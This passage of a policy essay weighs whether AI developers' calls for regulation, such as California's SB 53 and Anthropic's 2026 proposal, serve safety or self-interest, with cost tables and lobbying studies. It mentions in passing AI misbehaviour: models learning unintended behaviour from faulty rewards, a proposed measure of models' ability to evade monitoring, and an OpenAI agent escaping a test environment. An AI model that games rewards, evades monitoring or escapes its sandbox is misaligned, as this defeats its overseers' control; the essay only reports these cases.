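He also warned that limiting the first stage of training would encourage companies to put more effort into the second, reinforcement learning. He considers that stage riskier because a model that learns from badly designed rewards may learn behavior its developer did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and said it had evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

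These are strong arguments against using loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki suggested common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan wants the other measurements to cover a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore differ mainly over how much weight to give loss. They would still need to agree on the numbers and on who checks them.

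## Whether AI developers' calls serve the public or themselves

AI developers face two accusations that are hard to reconcile. Some investors and makers of freely downloadable models say that the leading companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that regulation will shut out competitors. Many safety advocates say that the same companies endorse weak rules while racing to build systems they call dangerous. The companies answer that the dangers are real and that none of them can slow down alone.

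### The accusation of regulatory capture

In June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. He set the story during US Prohibition (Fortune, 2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are companies that would profit if regulation kept competitors out. "The Baptists are naive ideologues, the Bootleggers are cynical operators," he wrote (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He expected the bootleggers to win and form a cartel. He wanted both large companies and start-ups to build AI aggressively, without government interference (The Decoder, *Will AI save the world?*).

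Other critics worried mainly about the effect on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were spreading fear of human extinction for that reason. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying". He warned that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

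David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of self-interest on 14 October 2025, two weeks after California adopted SB 53. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

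That second claim is hard to support. Anthropic never fully endorsed SB 1047, criticised the first version of New York's RAISE Act, and endorsed SB 53 only a few days before the final vote. State legislators wrote all three bills, and would probably have introduced them even if Anthropic had said nothing.

Most of these critics also had something to gain. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and helped fund the campaign against state regulation, and Meta was giving away its models' weights when LeCun spoke. Having something to gain does not refute the critics' argument or Anthropic's.

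### The developers' replies

Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as a powerful and somewhat unpredictable creature and called for appropriate fear. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the accusation "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Amodei issued a statement a week later. Market Briefs quotes his promise of "speaking honestly about risks and benefits".

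Amodei also said that Anthropic had no reason to damage start-ups because they were among its most important customers. That addresses only part of the charge. Most of those start-ups build products with Anthropic's models, whereas the critics were worried about companies that train competing models. A rule could hurt those competitors without driving away any of Anthropic's customers.

In November 2023, Altman wrote that he was "pro-regulation on frontier systems" and "against regulatory capture", and that government should avoid slowing down smaller companies. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments.

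The developers' main argument is the one in the two-firm example. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic said that without a law, companies "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". OpenAI made a similar argument when it proposed shared limits in November 2026.

The argument is plausible because several companies have models of similar ability, so customers could easily switch if one of them stopped. But a company that accepts this argument should support a strict law that binds every company. The argument gives much less reason to weaken that law or speed up the race in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

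### The accusation that they ask for too little

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company should slow down or strengthen its safeguards.

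A much larger group made a similar complaint on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories and that the share sale raised over $81 billion, the most in history.

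The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They presumably don't all mean the same thing by "self-serving regulation". An accelerationist may mean rules that shut out competitors, while a safety advocate may mean rules that leave Anthropic free to do as it likes. The Center for AI Safety holds the second view and charges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

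Some of the charges are better supported than others. The charge about racing has support in Anthropic's filing with regulators before the share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic is telling investors it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic could reply that this is why it wants limits that apply to everyone.

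The company did weaken its pledges in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It is less fair to say it did so "quietly", because SB 53 requires companies to publish such changes and the Center for AI Safety soon discussed this one in its newsletter.

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It sought changes that weakened SB 1047 and privately circulated a narrow federal bill in 2026. But it also backed a Massachusetts safety bill that year, while OpenAI objected to the bill's language on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

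Anthropic's September reply addressed its safeguards but not its lobbying. Its most detailed public answer about its lobbying is a June 2026 proposal that goes considerably further than the laws the company had endorsed before.

### What the rules cost

Regulation can only be a weapon against small competitors if it costs them a noticeable amount. SB 53 resembles a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collects several estimates of the proposed rule's cost.

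The department expected 5,000 hours of work a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first year's work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. An executive at a payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart himself calls this sort of estimate "heroic".

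A California study that Rinehart cites puts a lawyer's time at $100.61 an hour, so 333 hours would cost about $34,000 and 1,140 hours about $115,000. The table compares these costs with the revenue of three companies. The first is the size of Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. The last row shows the cost of a hypothetical, much stricter law that would occupy 50 employees at $500,000 each.

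| Yearly cost | Revenue of $67 billion | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34,000 (official estimate) | 0.00005% | 0.007% | 0.3% |
| $115,000 (highest chatbot estimate) | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| $815,500 (executive's highest estimate) | 0.001% | 0.2% | 8% |
| $25 million (invented, for a stricter law) | 0.04% | 5% | 250% |

SB 53 may require more work than the quarterly reports would have, since large developers must also write a safety plan and assess catastrophic risks. But the biggest companies were already doing most of this. Even if the cost were ten times the executive's estimate, it would be about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

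These numbers support the critics who call SB 53 weak more than those who call it a barrier to competitors. Clifford Chance (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

Sacks's complaint about a "frenzy" of state laws is stronger if many states act. Complying with fifty laws at $115,000 each, with no overlap in the work, would cost a company $5.7 million a year. For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, that is 1.1 percent of revenue, a real expense but hardly enough to drive it out of business.

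#### Who pays in Europe

Complying with European AI rules can take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company building a quality management system from scratch for high-risk AI would spend €193,000 to €330,000, then about €71,000 a year. For a company with €5 million in annual revenue, setting up the system would take 4 to 7 percent of a year's sales.

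These costs fall mainly on companies that sell AI for specific uses, such as screening job applicants. The large developers partly wanted this when they lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models. If their lobbying worked, it moved costs from themselves to their customers. The lobbying was self-interested, but it does not fit the advantage view well, because a developer gains little from making its customers' products more expensive.

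### Start-ups, challengers and open models

The thresholds in SB 53 largely answer the charge that it keeps new companies out. A start-up that trains no model above 10^26 operations has no obligations under the law. A training run of that size probably cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, so another $115,000 would be a minor expense for a company that could afford one.

Fast-growing challengers must still report on new models, because that duty does not depend on revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But the fuller duties begin only once a company can easily pay for them.

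According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also raised the bill's revenue threshold for large developers, which had been $100 million. This helped growing competitors, which would make little sense if the aim was to burden them. Removing the audits, however, helped the largest companies, including Anthropic.

Open-weight models raise a harder problem. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that SB 53 counts later modifications towards its computing threshold, so a small company that adapts a very large downloaded model may be unsure whether it has become a frontier developer. Clearer wording could fix that without weakening the law.

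Stricter laws could affect open models much more. In its June proposal, *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests that in extreme cases the government could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic could comply within hours because it runs its models on servers it controls, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Anthropic also proposes that developers protect their weights from theft, which would serve little purpose for a company that publishes them.

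Anthropic's proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the covered companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. Small open-weight developers would be exempt, but a large open-weight developer would face a burden that Anthropic does not. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against this proposal than against SB 53.

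Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is published, even if someone discovers that it can help build a biological weapon. That makes the rule harder on open models, but it also makes them riskier. A legislator who cared only about safety might therefore treat open and closed models differently.

The French developer Mistral, which publishes weights for many of its models, objects to leaving this judgement to its competitors. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk. This is a good reason to have an independent agency decide, but a weaker reason to have no rule.

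### Whether support outlasted the threat

OpenAI's support for licensing rose and fell with the threat of regulation, as the defence view predicts. Altman asked for licences when ChatGPT had alarmed Congress and several countries were considering new laws. Two years later, under an administration opposed to regulation, he rejected requiring government approval for releases.

Another possible explanation is that Altman came to think licensing would be clumsy, or that it would help China, whose developers had nearly caught up by early 2025. But he had asked for rules aimed at systems far more capable than those on sale, and by 2025 such systems were two years closer. Someone mainly concerned about the danger should have become keener on licensing, or at least explained why it had become less necessary.

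OpenAI returned to the idea of limits in November 2026, after the White House had obtained its accord on AI and one of OpenAI's own agents had got out of a test environment. The timing could reflect either new evidence of danger or new political pressure.

Anthropic, by contrast, backed California's SB 53 and opposed the moratorium on state laws in 2025, while the federal government was hostile to both positions. It had more to lose than to gain in Washington. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company later warned investors of this danger. The defence view still has some support here, since California was likely to pass some AI law after the veto of SB 1047, and SB 53 was a mild one.

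Amodei wrote that the company asked only for transparency at first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Early laws, he argued, might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, citing Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. He now wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with power to block or reverse a model's release.

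His account is consistent with the responsibility view, because Anthropic asked for stronger regulation as evidence of harm grew. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because it justifies the company's opposition to strict rules when it was smallest. Anthropic made the stronger request when, as Amodei observed, policymakers were becoming more open to regulation, so the rules it asked for had some chance of passing.

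### Whether the rules go beyond existing practice

SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did, and a company gives up little by endorsing such a law. Anthropic answered that under the law, commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*).

Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause within two months of SB 53 taking effect. The law did not hold the company to its strictest promises, although disclosure let critics object promptly.

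The June proposal goes much further. It would require a risk report every six months, annual certification that the company had followed its own safety plan, and a published review by an outside evaluator with access to unredacted documents. Fines would rise with global revenue. An agency could stop further releases if a company skipped the evaluation or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic already did some of this voluntarily, but no government could have fined it or stopped its releases for failing to.

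The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn was narrower than its June proposal, which did not require a disaster to be imminent before the government could block a model. The June proposal did, however, offer legislators a choice of enforcement powers and suggest they might start with a lighter version. The difference fits the defence view, which predicts that a company will ask for less in private drafts than in public proposals. Anthropic explained that the draft left out some of what it wanted, but this is less persuasive because the missing parts included the strongest ones.

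The proposal also says that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes something at least as strong, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Philip Morris spent years demanding such protection. Anthropic deserves credit for opposing it both in this document and when an Illinois bill offered it.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes another passage from the share sale filing, in which Anthropic warns that regulation it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". The passage is weak evidence that Anthropic expects its proposals to hurt its business, because lawyers write these warnings to cover everything that might go wrong. Even if the advantage view were right, the company would be unlikely to tell investors that it planned to burden its competitors.

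### Studies of AI lobbying

Researchers have mostly studied how AI companies influence policy, and have found it harder to measure how much influence they have. Kevin Wei and colleagues, some of them affiliated with RAND, interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), which examines what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it.

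| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. This worry is closer to the safety advocates' complaint than to Andreessen's. However, the sample is small, and the figures are counts of how many people mentioned each channel, so they do not show that lobbying changed any particular law.

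Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety techniques, including companies' tests of their own models, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. SB 53 partly fits this description, since each company writes the plan it has to follow. Yew and Judge analyse how companies use and describe these techniques, but do not measure the effect on regulators.

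Jason and Susan Yackee measured commenters' influence on regulation by comparing almost 1,700 public comments with the final text of more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments influenced the rules, while other comments did not. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines how public comments introduce evidence to AI regulators, cites their work. Researchers could apply the same method to drafts of AI laws, but it wouldn't capture what companies ask for in private meetings, which may differ from their public comments.

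Drawing on interviews and lobbying papers, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in 2025 that the large model developers had privileged access to the drafters of the EU's code of practice. The final code was still stricter than SB 53, and Meta refused to sign it.

*Law Proofing the Future* lists reasons to expect capture to be a particular danger in AI: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that industries other than AI developers might also capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies may want rules that protect them from AI, whether or not those rules make anyone safer.

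### How AI differs from CFCs and cigarettes

DuPont could expect to sell a more expensive coolant once governments limited the old one. AI developers have nothing comparable to sell if a law stops them from releasing a powerful model. Their support for such a law is therefore better evidence of concern than DuPont's support for the coolant limits was, as long as the law would restrict them in practice.

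Some developers, however, can sell safety as part of the product. Businesses that worry about leaks or accidents may prefer a model from a company with a good reputation, and a law restricting open models would send some of those models' users to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Closed models could then serve the same role as DuPont's substitutes. But the developers would gain only from rules that restrict open models, so their support for other limits needs a different explanation.

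Philip Morris had about half of a shrinking market, and restrictions on advertising and new products could help it keep that share. The AI market is growing too fast for its leading companies to want it frozen. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from about $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion. If a limit on new models had cut that growth to 30 percent, the company's revenue would have been about $1.7 billion lower in those three months. That difference is over 2,000 times the table's highest estimate of the cost of a year of reporting.

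AI companies endorse reporting rules more readily than rules that would slow them down, partly because reporting costs them almost nothing and slowing down could cost billions. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does. Amodei later announced a delay to training, which suggests some willingness to act first. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the delay was and what the company gave up.

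By the time regulation passed, scientists could say fairly precisely what CFCs and cigarettes did. AI models change every few months, and many of the harms that worry people have not happened. This makes it easy for a company to support regulation in general terms, because it can later say that a particular bill targets the wrong risk. It also makes legislators more dependent on developers for tests and definitions. But a developer that doesn't know who will lead in two years cannot easily design a rule to hurt its rivals, and the rule may end up restraining the developer itself.

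Uncertainty also gives companies a respectable reason to wait. Amodei's case for requiring only transparency in 2023 and 2024 resembles DuPont's case for more research in the 1970s. Both companies said that regulating before there was enough evidence could do harm. Anthropic asked for laws to collect that evidence in the meantime, whereas DuPont asked Congress to wait and paid for research itself. But waiting for proof raises the same problem in both cases, since some of the harms Amodei fears would be irreversible by the time anyone had proved them.

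American AI developers also face a kind of foreign competition that cigarette makers did not. A foreign company selling cigarettes in America has to obey American law, whereas Chinese AI developers can train models outside American jurisdiction and publish the weights for anyone to download. DuPont's position was closer to the AI developers', and it pressed for a treaty that would also bind European producers. The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepSeek helped draft a Chinese safety standard for generative AI, but that the standard is voluntary and does not mention the most extreme risks.

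An American company that supports a costly rule its Chinese competitors escape is taking a commercial risk, which makes its support more credible. A company that dislikes a rule can also use those competitors as an excuse to oppose it. Anthropic has also advocated export controls on advanced chips, which slow Chinese developers directly and cost Anthropic little, since chipmakers lose the sales. Those controls may be justified on security grounds, but they are the clearest case of an AI developer asking for a policy that mainly burdens its competitors.
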